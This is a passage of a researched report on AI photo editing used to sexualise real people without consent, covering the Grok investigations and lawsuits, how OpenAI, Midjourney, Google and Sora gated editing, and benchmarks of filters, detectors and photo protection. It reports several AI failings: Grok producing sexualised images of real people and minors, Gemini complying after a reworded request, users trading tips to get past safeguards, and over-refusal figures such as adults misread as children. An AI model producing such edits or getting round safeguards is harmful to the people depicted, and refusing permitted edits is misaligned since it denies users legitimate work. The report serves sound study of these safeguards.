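The European Commission opened its formal investigation under the Digital Services Act in early 2026, and Vergnolle still described the outcome as open on 3 December, the week an EU ban on undressing tools took effect. An older case against X does not settle the Grok investigation. In that case, the EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, and on 15 July 2026 it accepted the changes X had proposed to remedy the breaches, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026)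 reports.

In California, Bonta told Reuters in February that his office was still pursuing xAI and building a programme to hold AI companies accountable (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *United States of America* (2026), lists the case as under investigation, with the January letter as the latest step.

Private claimants moved faster. Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) describes the class action for minors from the plaintiffs' side. The suit alleges that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a tool that people used to make CSAM of real children, and that some of the profit came from licensing the tool to other companies' apps. If that is right, restrictions on X alone could not have contained the problem, because the same model was available under other names.

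Another class action comes from a woman who posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had altered it. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports her complaint that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the images with such filtering. The second claim goes too far, because *No Safe Dose* still found unsafe results after filtering. Cleaner data would probably have made Grok worse at producing such images, but Grok would still have needed to refuse these requests.

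Virginia and Oregon rely on their consumer protection laws. Oregon argues that the companies promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who hadn't agreed to them. This approach avoids having to prove who made each picture, because the complaint concerns what the companies sold and how they described it. It may be harder to apply when the person in the picture never used either product. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon also wants the company to give up any profits from the tool. If the court agrees, it will have to work out how much of Grok's income came from the image editor, including what subscribers paid after 9 January.

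## How OpenAI, Google and Midjourney released photo editing

X opened Grok's photo editing to everybody and added restrictions once the abuse was under way. OpenAI did the opposite, letting nobody edit realistic faces in 2022 and loosening its rules in steps since then. Google and Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to its own image generator, later had to decide how much to restrict photo editing. All three run their models on their own servers, so they can change rules quickly and see what users ask for. They have published much more about their rules than about what people did under them.

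### DALL-E 2 and the ban on faces

OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people, and asked early users not to share realistic images that included faces. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on 18 May that users had made more than 3 million images, and that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations, and OpenAI deactivated those accounts. Even if users had downloaded every image, there would have been at most about 1,500 flags and 450 violations. But these users had waited for access and could lose it, so their behavior is a poor guide to what the public would have done.

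(OpenAI's own dates for this period don't quite agree. Jang's post puts the start of the preview in April, while the timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) has March.)

In June OpenAI let testers share realistic faces as long as the people in them didn't exist. According to the email quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, two new restrictions made this possible. DALL-E now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, not just politicians as before, and it stopped users from uploading human faces to generate similar ones.

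The upload ban lasted about three months. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) includes OpenAI's letter announcing the change. According to the letter, users wanted to try out hairstyles and change the backgrounds of family photos, filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to show patients possible results. OpenAI said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content while reducing false alarms. Users still needed the consent of anyone in an uploaded photo, and PetaPixel questioned how OpenAI would enforce this.

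When PetaPixel published its article on 20 September, people still needed an invitation to use DALL-E. OpenAI dropped the waitlist by the end of the month, when more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. Because it lifted its restriction on faces and opened access to everyone within about ten days, OpenAI would struggle to separate the effects of the two changes even with its own logs.

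It is hard to show that the ban prevented much misuse. From August, while it was still in force, people could edit any face in Stable Diffusion. Large-scale sexual abuse of DALL-E 2 also doesn't seem to have followed when the ban ended, which suggests that the other safeguards were preventing most of the abuse.

### Midjourney's trusted subscribers

Two years later, most AI editing tools still worked only on pictures that the same model had generated. TechRadar's *Meld your photos with your imagination* suggests that companies may have held back because they feared users would alter pictures of real people. Midjourney had its own reasons to be careful, having closed its free tier in March 2023 after fake images spread on social media. It didn't bring the tier back until August 2024.

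In October 2024 Midjourney announced an editor for uploaded images and told users it was "not sure how to precisely restrict deployment", as The Decoder reported in *Midjourney tests new AI image editor for uploaded images* (2024). Midjourney surveyed users about who should get the tool first. By 24 October it was testing the editor with yearly subscribers, people who had paid monthly for the past year, and anyone who had generated at least 10,000 images.

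Midjourney's *External Image Editor* describes a tool that offered inpainting on any photo. Users could also "retexture" a picture, meaning the program estimates the shape of the scene and gives it new surfaces and lighting. This is structure control in which the software prepares the structure map for the user.

Midjourney released the editor with a new automatic moderator, which checks the prompt, the uploaded image, the painted mask and the result together. More precise control gives the provider more information here, because the mask shows which part of the image the request concerns. If a user paints over a woman's dress and types something bland, the prompt and photograph alone would not show that the request concerns her dress.

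The entry rule measured loyalty, which is only loosely related to good intentions. An account with 10,000 images could belong to an illustrator or to someone like the prolific makers on the 4chan board. But all the chosen users had a history they would lose if Midjourney banned them. X relied on the same principle when it limited Grok's editing to subscribers, but only after the abuse had happened, and it accepted anyone who paid that day.

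Midjourney later opened the editor to all membership tiers in an undated announcement, *Editor improvements and more*, that also covers new features for its V7 model. PetaPixel's *Midjourney V7 Launches With ‘Draft Mode’ That Costs Less* (2025) dates the first test version of V7 to 4 April 2025, so newer subscribers waited more than five months for the editor. Midjourney told them at the same time to expect fewer blocked prompts. It did not report how many abusive edits occurred during the trial or how many harmless prompts its moderator had been blocking, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented any misuse.

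### Real people in ChatGPT, March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT that was built into the GPT-4o model and could edit uploaded photographs. The safeguards for its predecessor, DALL-E 3, had included refusals by ChatGPT, prompt classifiers and blocklists. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes what the new system allowed at launch.

| Who is in the picture | Rule at launch |
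|---|---|
| Adult in an uploaded photo | Editing allowed, but OpenAI tries to block erotic, hateful and some violent results |
| Adult public figure | Same rules, and the person can opt out |
| Public figure under 18 | OpenAI tries to block realistic images |
| Child in a realistic uploaded photo | No editing |
| Invented child | Realistic images allowed, within the other rules |

OpenAI had tried to stop DALL-E from depicting public figures at all, so this was a large change. Only public figures could opt out. Even if private people had been able to, a model with no information about them couldn't match their faces in uploaded photos to their names.

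Joanne Jang, who had written the cautious 2022 update, now oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI and explained the new approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports her view that AI lab employees shouldn't decide what other people may create. The older rules had also blocked harmless edits. BGR quotes her example of the model refusing to make someone in a picture look heavier, which unintentionally implied that being heavier was offensive.

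To enforce the rule about children, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts each upload into one of three groups: no realistic person, realistic adult, or realistic child. It set the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the photographs of children but recognised only 77.6% of the 919 photographs of adults as adults.

The addendum doesn't give the number of adults the classifier mistook for children, but the published figures imply a minimum. The classifier missed about 206 adults. It detected a realistic person in 99% of the 2,033 photographs that contained one, so it labelled only about 20 of them as containing nobody. At least 186 of the missed adults, or about one in five of all the adults tested, must therefore have been classified as children. If ordinary uploads resemble the test set, which OpenAI may have filled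 with difficult faces, ChatGPT would have refused to let about a fifth of adults edit their own photos. In return, the classifier identified 97% of the children.

The addendum also contains some of the clearest published evidence on the downsides of stricter screening. OpenAI tested its filters with and without an extra layer that lets the chat model decline a request before the image generator runs.

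| Test | Violating output, filters only | With chat refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic text prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the outside testers' conversations, the extra layer removed about a third of the violations but more than doubled the refusals of requests that broke no rule. The testers had been trying to get past the safeguards, so even their permitted requests probably came close to breaking the rules. With realistic prompts, the extra layer had little effect on violations or mistaken refusals. That test used only text, so it didn't measure how often ChatGPT refused ordinary edits to holiday photos.

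### Gemini and the reports of December 2025

Google's *Image editing now available in Gemini app* (2025) announced photo editing for business and education customers that August and excluded users under 18 "for now". Because those customers included schools, the age limit kept the tool from pupils who might have used it on photos of classmates. The limit applied to the person making the edit, whereas OpenAI's rule about children applied to the people shown in it. An adult editing a photograph of a 15-year-old would therefore be subject to OpenAI's rule but not Google's age limit, though Google's other policies would still apply.

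Google and OpenAI both improved their editors at the end of the year. Google released Nano Banana Pro, which is particularly good at altering existing photos, in November. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Images in mid-December. OpenAI promised that the model would change only what the user asked for and keep people's appearance consistent, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Adds Realism to Its Powerful Image Generator* (2025).

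About a week later, WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported that users were trading tips for getting revealing pictures out of Gemini, in a thread on a Reddit forum with more than 200,000 followers. Most of the images in the thread were entirely synthetic, but one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked for a version showing her in a bikini, and another user replied with the fake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED contacted it, and it banned the forum. In WIRED's limited tests, the chatbots also turned photos of clothed women into bikini pictures.

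The companies' replies, reported in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025), help explain how this could happen. Google pointed to its ban on sexually explicit content, which a picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't clearly break. OpenAI's policy did cover the case, since it forbids altering another person's likeness without consent, but ChatGPT can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented. OpenAI had also loosened its limits on adult bodies in nonsexual settings earlier that year. That change would help a swimwear shop, but it also makes it harder to refuse an edit that is harmful only because the woman didn't agree to it.

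WIRED documented one exchange and a handful of its own tests, which show that both products could do this but not how often, and nobody has published a rate. Because the picture came back in a private chat, the route was at least more awkward than Grok's, which opened within a week of the article. People also wouldn't have needed a forum for tips if the chatbots had complied every time.

Almost a year later, the companies were still applying their rules about clothing unevenly. The Guardian tested four chatbots in autumn 2026 after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman without her hijab and long dress. Nobody knows what software made it. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from a picture of a woman when asked. Gemini first refused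 to alter someone's appearance without their consent, then produced an equivalent picture when the journalists reworded the request. Claude refused, though it has no image editor. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) adds that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses.

The woman in the test picture was AI-generated, so no real person was harmed, and a system that could detect this might reasonably have complied. Gemini evidently couldn't, since it treated her as real. These few requests suggest that the companies have trained their systems to recognise nudity better than they recognise exposure that matters to the person in the picture.

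### More control and fewer violations in 2026

Image editing became more precise during 2026. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on 8 September, was much better at keeping people looking like themselves. The model also lets users start from a sketch, a form of structure control. OpenAI acknowledged that, without safeguards, the added realism could make deepfakes more convincing. The company has since announced Images 2.6, so the results below are for the previous version.

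OpenAI tested two variants of Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce violations. Violating images got past its safeguards for 1.09% of the prompts with one variant and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 in April. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. In the sexual category, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52% for the better variant, which would be consistent with a drop from four violating images to one in a test of 193 prompts.

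Extra precision therefore didn't visibly weaken the safeguards, at least in this test. But filtering mattered much more for sexual content than for other categories. Across all categories, 77% of the hostile prompts led to a harmless picture. In the sexual category only 10.4% did, and OpenAI's checks blocked nearly all the rest.

The prompt check still adds a good deal of protection, though it may also block harmless requests. Without it, more than three times as many violating images would have got through in the main April test of Images 2.0, described in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026).

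OpenAI does not report a separate result for edits of real people's photographs. It puts compromising depictions of real people in an "other" category with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also have no equivalent of the 2025 figures for permitted requests that the system refused, so violations may have fallen because the filters improved or because they now refuse more requests of every kind.

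In October 2026 OpenAI added an alternative to refusing requests. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) reports that ChatGPT was to turn certain election images into cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for evidence. Pearl thought the protection was weak, and the article includes an image of someone destroying ballots that was made with ChatGPT. The idea makes sense for political fakes, which do damage when people believe them. It wouldn't help a woman who had been digitally undressed, because a recognisable cartoon can humiliate her too.

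### Sora and the person in the picture

None of these filters can detect whether the person depicted consented. OpenAI tried a different approach in its Sora app, launched on 30 September 2025 with the video model Sora 2. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users initially couldn't upload videos or pictures of realistic people, or generate public figures from a prompt. Sora blocked depictions of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo.

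To opt in, people recorded their own appearance and voice and chose who could use them. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), only the person depicted could grant access, and they could withdraw it at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that included them, even drafts that other people had never shared. Because permission came from the depicted person's account, OpenAI no longer had to take the video creator's word that the person had consented.

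OpenAI also applied stricter filters to these videos. In its tests on sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters missed 1.6% of unsafe outputs and blocked 2.4% of harmless ones, compared with 4.0% and 3.8% for sexual content without a likeness. The two sets of prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the stricter filtering doesn't seem to have hindered users who had permission very much.

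Most of the trouble involved people who had not opted in. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* describes clips from the app flooding other social networks, many of them showing well-known people. Some had opted in, but others had not, including the actor Bryan Cranston, whose voice and face appeared in videos during the invitation-only launch. The dead could not opt in or object, and users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until OpenAI paused depictions of him in mid-October at his estate's request. OpenAI also let representatives of recently deceased people ask for the same protection.

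Hollywood's talent agencies also complained. United Talent Agency demanded "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" (MPR News, 2025). In the following days, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards against copying the voices and faces of people who hadn't opted in.

In the autumn OpenAI extended Sora's cameo feature to pets, objects and invented characters, each with its own permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*. The celebrity-video company Cameo had just sued over the name, and OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters".

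At launch, OpenAI's example of a preference was that your likeness should always wear a fedora. By 23 March 2026, *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026) also described an optional stricter mode that limited major changes to people's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. OpenAI probably added this mode because some people were unhappy with how their likeness had been used. Consent to appear in other people's videos is very broad, and most people probably can't foresee what strangers will do with it.

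In the same post OpenAI relaxed one of the launch restrictions, letting users make videos from photographs of friends and family if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. This brought back the weakness of the 2022 rule for DALL-E 2, because the person in the photo no longer had to do anything. OpenAI seems to have recognised this weakness, since it applied tighter filters to these videos than to those made through the likeness feature, and even tighter ones to photos of children and people who looked young.

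OpenAI ended Sora on 26 April 2026, less than five weeks after that post and less than seven months after the launch. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the consent feature failed. It never published how many people had used the feature, how often they revoked access or how many videos they reported. Its description of the safeguards in Images 2.5 includes no similar feature, so people have no way to find out if a stranger edits their photos in ChatGPT.

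### Costs and displacement

| Choice | What legitimate users lost | What abusers could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the control | Everyone lost it, including the surgeon and the filmmakers | Stable Diffusion, from August 2022 |
| Limiting it to known accounts | Newer customers waited for months | An established account, or another service |
| Screening each request | Some harmless edits failed, probably more often for young-looking adults | Requests that are harmful only because the person hasn't agreed |
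| Letting the depicted person decide | Nobody could include a friend who hadn't opted in | Likenesses of people outside the system, and of people who had given broad permission |

Withholding a control is the easiest choice to enforce, but it affects everyone who had a good use for it. Screening affects far more people, though each of them loses less. If one in a hundred harmless edits fails, few users will leave, but at the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, that rate would mean about 40 million failures a week. Only Sora's approach addressed consent directly. It works best when the provider also blocks the likeness of everyone who hasn't opted in, which is practical for a new video app but much less so for a photo editor that people use on pictures of weddings and football teams.

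None of the companies has shown that its choice reduced total abuse, but there is some evidence of what happened on other sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that the main website of Clothoff, a well-known undressing service, received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. Ten leading sites together drew more than 10 million visits.

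Most people who want a fully nude fake probably go straight to a site that advertises one, and never depended on ChatGPT or Gemini. Refusals by the large providers are a less likely explanation for the growth of undressing sites, because the sites grew while the mainstream tools were becoming more permissive. OpenAI had relaxed its rules in March, and Google had opened photo editing in August. Some of Clothoff's growth may also have come from competitors that closed or from visitors who had used its other addresses.

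Grok provides the closest thing to a test of whether refusals reduce casual abuse. Undressing sites were already open when X let everyone edit photos with Grok in December 2025, yet users then made millions of sexualised images. Most of them had probably not been using those sites. They used a free tool that was readily available and rarely refused. If so, the refusals built into ChatGPT and Gemini, though imperfect, probably prevent a lot of abuse by people who would not look for another tool, but do very little to stop those who would.

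## Tests of filters, detectors and photo protection

Large providers test their own filters with prompts they choose, and they decide which results to publish. Outside researchers can't see a company's logs, but they can send the same requests to several image editors and count the refusals. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of test cases called EditSafetyBench, and its results show how much the filters take the uploaded photograph into account.

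### How filters react to the picture and to the words

The team took 660 images from an existing collection, in 11 categories based on OpenAI's content policy, such as violence, hate, sexual content and politics. Each category has 30 safe and 30 unsafe images, half of them made by people and half by AI. To avoid borderline cases, it scored the collection with OpenAI's moderation service and kept the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

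The test pairs every image with the same nine instructions. Three are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three would reduce harm, such as blurring private details. The other three have openly harmful wording, such as a request to make unsafe content more prominent. Because the instructions are the same for every image, any difference in how a system treats safe and unsafe images must come from the images.

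That makes 660 × 9 = 5,940 pairs. The team sent them all to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT image model, Alibaba's Qwen editor and the open Qwen model behind Alibaba's service, which they ran on their own machines. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked.

| Request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen service | Qwen run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit, safe image | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
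| Neutral edit, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Harm-reducing edit, safe image | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Harm-reducing edit, unsafe image | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Harmful wording, safe image | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Harmful wording, unsafe image | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

When the wording was harmful, Gemini refused 87.1% of requests and GPT refused 81.6%, across safe and unsafe images combined. Whether the image was safe or unsafe changed these rates by less than half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues conclude that the words override the picture, but this is partly a ceiling effect, because harmful wording already triggers refusal more than four times in five and leaves little room for an increase. With neutral wording, an unsafe image raised refusals by about 14 points in Gemini and 16 in GPT, so both systems take some account of the uploaded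 image.

The 24.2% and 22.4% figures may not be too low. The benchmark counts every refusal of a neutral edit to an unsafe image as a success, though the team acknowledges that this is debatable. The unsafe images include a political category, which covers protests and politicians, and a news photographer has good reason to brighten a picture of a riot.

The refusals of harm-reducing edits are a better sign that something is wrong with the filters. Gemini and GPT refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, almost as high a share as for routine touch-ups. A filter based on an edit's effect on the picture would treat those two kinds of request very differently.

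### Sexual images are the exception

Restrictions were by far the strongest for sexual images. Across all nine instructions, GPT carried out 60.4% of the edits to safe images in the sexual category but only 14.8% of the edits to unsafe ones, while Gemini carried out 65.2% and 24.4%. Even Qwen's service, which let nearly everything else through, blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual images. Only a third of the instructions had harmful wording, so GPT must have refused at least 78% of the harmless-sounding edits to unsafe sexual images.

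On unsafe political images, by contrast, GPT carried out 70.4% of requests, about the rate expected if it had considered only the words. It edited hateful images slightly more often (68.1%) than their safe counterparts (65.9%). Yang and colleagues think nudity stands out because companies have used nudity classifiers for more than a decade, whereas hate and politics depend much more on context. An uploaded image therefore makes checking easier when the provider has a good classifier for what it shows, but in this test the providers used that evidence mostly to check for nudity.

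This strength is of limited use against undressing, because the uploaded photo shows a clothed person. The team also tested 200 everyday photographs from another collection. GPT refused 68.5% of the requests with harmful wording, and Gemini refused 88.8%. None of the instructions involved undressing a person, so these figures don't show how often such a request would succeed.

EditSafetyBench scores only whether a system accepted a request. A system that accepted may still have returned a harmless picture, as happened with most of the hostile prompts in OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5. EditSafetyBench tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 mini, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. OpenAI now says it analyses uploads and prompts together, which is where EditSafetyBench found a weakness. Nobody has published a repeat of the test on the newer systems.

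The comparison between the two versions of Qwen should stay valid for longer. Run locally, the model refused none of the 5,940 requests. Alibaba's service uses the same model but blocked 6.8%, so those blocks must come from something Alibaba added around it. Other developers of open models, such as Black Forest Labs, try to train the model itself to resist some misuse, but nearly all of Qwen's protection depends on who is running it.

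### Removing children from the training data

Without a filter around the model, what it learned in training matters more. Child-protection organisations have urged developers to remove pictures of children from any training set that also contains adult sexual material. Removing only CSAM isn't enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing images of children from training data prevents a model from generating such material. They used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of the children in their test data. At that rate, filtering a collection of billions of images would leave millions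 of images of children in it.

Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 attempts were still enough to get one with high probability. For example, if each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. Children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Most of this protection disappeared when the team trained a filtered model further on pictures of children, and they showed that this can happen even after perfect filtering.

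Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Filtering also affected harmless uses. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and they were less likely to draw a young woman when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. The experiments covered only images generated from text. Filtering probably protects even less against photo editing, because the photograph already shows the person.

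### Detecting an edit after it has spread

Platforms and fact-checkers may still want to recognise a fake once it is circulating. Most detectors are trained on fully generated images, so the researchers studying 4chan needed a special one for photographs edited to undress people.

Many of these studies report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real photograph. AUC is 50 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect detector.

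Detection depends heavily on the size of the edit. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors, trained only on whole-image fakes, on about 337,000 inpainted photographs and 31,000 real ones. All three did little better than guessing when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and they improved substantially above 20%. The best one matched its usual performance on whole-image fakes only when the edit covered about 65%. A detector might therefore notice an altered body in a full-length portrait but miss the same edit to one person in a class photo.

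Edits made with newer programs also seemed much harder to detect. The best detector scored between 88 and 90 on four earlier inpainting programs but only 41 to 45 on Adobe Firefly and FLUX. However, the Firefly and FLUX edits covered 5.5% of the picture on average, compared with 56% for the others. The gap reflects both better editors and smaller edits, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

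In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on both tasks, using images from recent models, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. Detectors that had scored 91 to 96% on an older benchmark scored 52 to 79% on whole-image fakes and 43 to 67% on photographs with local edits, such as a removed or replaced object. The team then retrained the detectors on the output of Qwen-Image, a more recent generator. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives real and fake pictures equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

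| Detector | Whole-image fakes, original training | Local edits, original training | Whole-image fakes, retrained | Local edits, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 56.0% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 60.6% |
| DINO-Det | 76.5% | 58.2% | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 62.2% |
| DDA | 67.7% | 66.9% | 84.0% | 62.4% |
| FPD (the team's own) | 79.8% | 63.4% | 96.0% | 63.2% |

Before retraining, the detectors' performance on the two tasks was closer than the ranges suggest, and B-Free, whose training had included inpainted images, was better at local edits. Retraining made every detector in the table good at spotting whole-image fakes but barely helped with local edits. Because the new training data contained only whole-image fakes, this shows that the skill doesn't carry over to local edits, but it leaves open whether detectors could learn to spot local edits from examples.

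### Recognising the editor instead of the edit

*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on real photographs that Google's Nano Banana had edited from written instructions, focusing on edits to part of the picture. No existing detector scored above 58 AUC. After training on these edits, a small vision-language model reached 93, and three older forensic detectors reached between 98.7 and 100.

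The detectors scored well mostly because they had learned to recognise Nano Banana. When the team undid the edit but the picture had still been through Nano Banana, the detectors still flagged it. When the team used a different editor on the same photographs, the vision-language model's score fell to 67 and the other detectors' scores fell to between 41 and 70.

This happens because an instruction-based editor redraws the whole image, including the parts that look unchanged. Nano Banana leaves a faint trace across the entire image, whereas classic inpainting can leave a seam around the altered region. When the vision-language model classified a picture as edited and had to mark the altered area, it marked the entire image 65% of the time.

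A detector of this kind would flag a holiday photo with a brightened sky as readily as a photo edited to undress a woman. As AI editing becomes routine, detecting it becomes less useful for judging whether anyone has been wronged. Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to predict the purpose of an edit. On familiar types of edit, the models were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always guessing the most common purpose. On new types, they did no better than that guess.

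Detectors also do poorly on images that people have really shared. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images from news coverage, fact-checks and social media, and on 638 genuine photographs. The original photograph was available for 20 of the edits, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from outside a shop, and the altered photo was then used as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector classified both photos in that pair correctly. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but people used these edits to mislead others.

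General-purpose models such as Gemini did best in this test, averaging 73% balanced accuracy against 58% for dedicated visual detectors. Some of that advantage came from the post in which the picture appeared. The researchers had 126 images both as the original post and as the picture alone, and the general-purpose models' detection rate for fakes was 12.8 percentage points lower with the picture alone. The models also used information about events. One rejected an image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Such information would not be available for a stranger's beach photograph.

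### What a label does for the person in the picture

Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that even a perfect detector would not address the harm sexual deepfakes do to the people they depict. They distinguish this from the harm to viewers, whom a fake may deceive. A label saying "made with AI" corrects the viewer's mistake, but the victim's colleagues can still see the picture.

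The argument has good support. The MrDeepFakes study noted that viewers often already know the videos are fake. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, rejected labels in a case of this kind because "the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images".

Qiwei and colleagues add that labels could make matters worse. If a platform labels such pictures instead of removing them, an abuser can stay within the rules by admitting that the picture is fake. Someone whose real intimate photographs have leaked loses the chance to say they are fabricated if a detector classifies them as authentic.

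Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, can show that a Google tool was involved, and C2PA metadata can record later changes to a file, though that metadata is easily lost when the file is shared. Neither records whether the person pictured consented. An undressing service also has no reason to mark its output.

The team read 39 of the most cited papers on deepfakes and synthetic images from 2020 to 2025 to show that researchers have neglected the people depicted. Thirty-four never mentioned intimate imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none designed a defence against it. The search used words such as "detection", "forensics" and "watermark", so it probably missed other kinds of defence, and the result applies more to detection research than to the whole field. The paper also claims that intimate imagery probably makes up more than half of all use of generative AI. The evidence it cites,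 mainly Grok's output in January and a 2023 report on deepfake videos, falls far short of supporting that claim.

The objection to public labels does not depend on that claim. The case for detectors is stronger when only the platform sees the results. Qiwei and colleagues themselves suggest using detectors this way, sending suspected fakes to a moderator who handles them like any other NCII. Authenticity can also matter to the person depicted. Investigators looking for abused children need to know which pictures record real abuse, and Creţu and colleagues warn that AI-generated material may hinder them.

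### Altering a photograph so that editors fail on it

All of these checks come after someone has asked for the picture or already made it. Photo protection is meant to work earlier. Before posting a photograph, its owner adds a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice, which should make an image editor produce garbage. In symbols:

protected photo = photo + noise, with no pixel changing by more than a small limit

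If the limit were 8, for example, a pixel with brightness 200 could end up between 192 and 208. To choose the noise, a program runs part of an image model on the photograph and measures the output. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that disrupts the output most, then repeats this several hundred times. The resulting noise looks random to a person but is tuned to disrupt one particular model.

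Published photo protection methods disrupt different parts of the image-editing process. PhotoGuard targets the network that compresses the photograph, and DiffusionGuard targets the model's first guess at the noise. AdvPaint disrupts attention, the mechanism that links the prompt to areas of the picture. DiffVax trains a separate network to add protective noise in a single pass.

In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) ran the first test of these methods against undressing. They note that earlier tests mostly used edits that keep the person and change the background. An abuser keeps the face and setting and changes the body, so a method could pass the earlier tests and still fail to protect anyone from undressing.

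Testing on photographs of real people would have meant making the images the defence should prevent, so the team generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who don't exist. They made three pictures for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings, and each picture had 11 masks covering different regions. They applied the four methods to the pictures, ran an inpainting model on the results, and measured how sexualised the output was, how natural it looked and whether the face was still recognisable.

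The main measure adds two numbers. The first is 1 if a program detects an exposed intimate body part and 0 otherwise, and the second is the share of skin exposed, from 0 to 1. The team converts the total, S, into a defence score:

defence score = 1 − S/2

The table shows each method's scores for protecting the photograph against an edit to the body. A score of 1 means the output contained no nudity, and a score near 0 means the edit fully succeeded. AdvPaint's best result had an average S of 0.098, which gives a score of 1 − 0.049 = 0.951.

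| Method | Edited region exactly as the method assumed | Slightly larger region | Body and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.489 | 0.146 | 0.194 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.257 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 | 0.739 | 0.385 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 | 0.159 | 0.278 |

The unprotected photograph in the first row scored 0.489 in the first column because the inpainting model often failed by itself. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse there than no protection. DiffVax did somewhat better, but with noise that anyone could see. Only AdvPaint gave strong protection, and only when the exact area the editor would redraw was known in advance.

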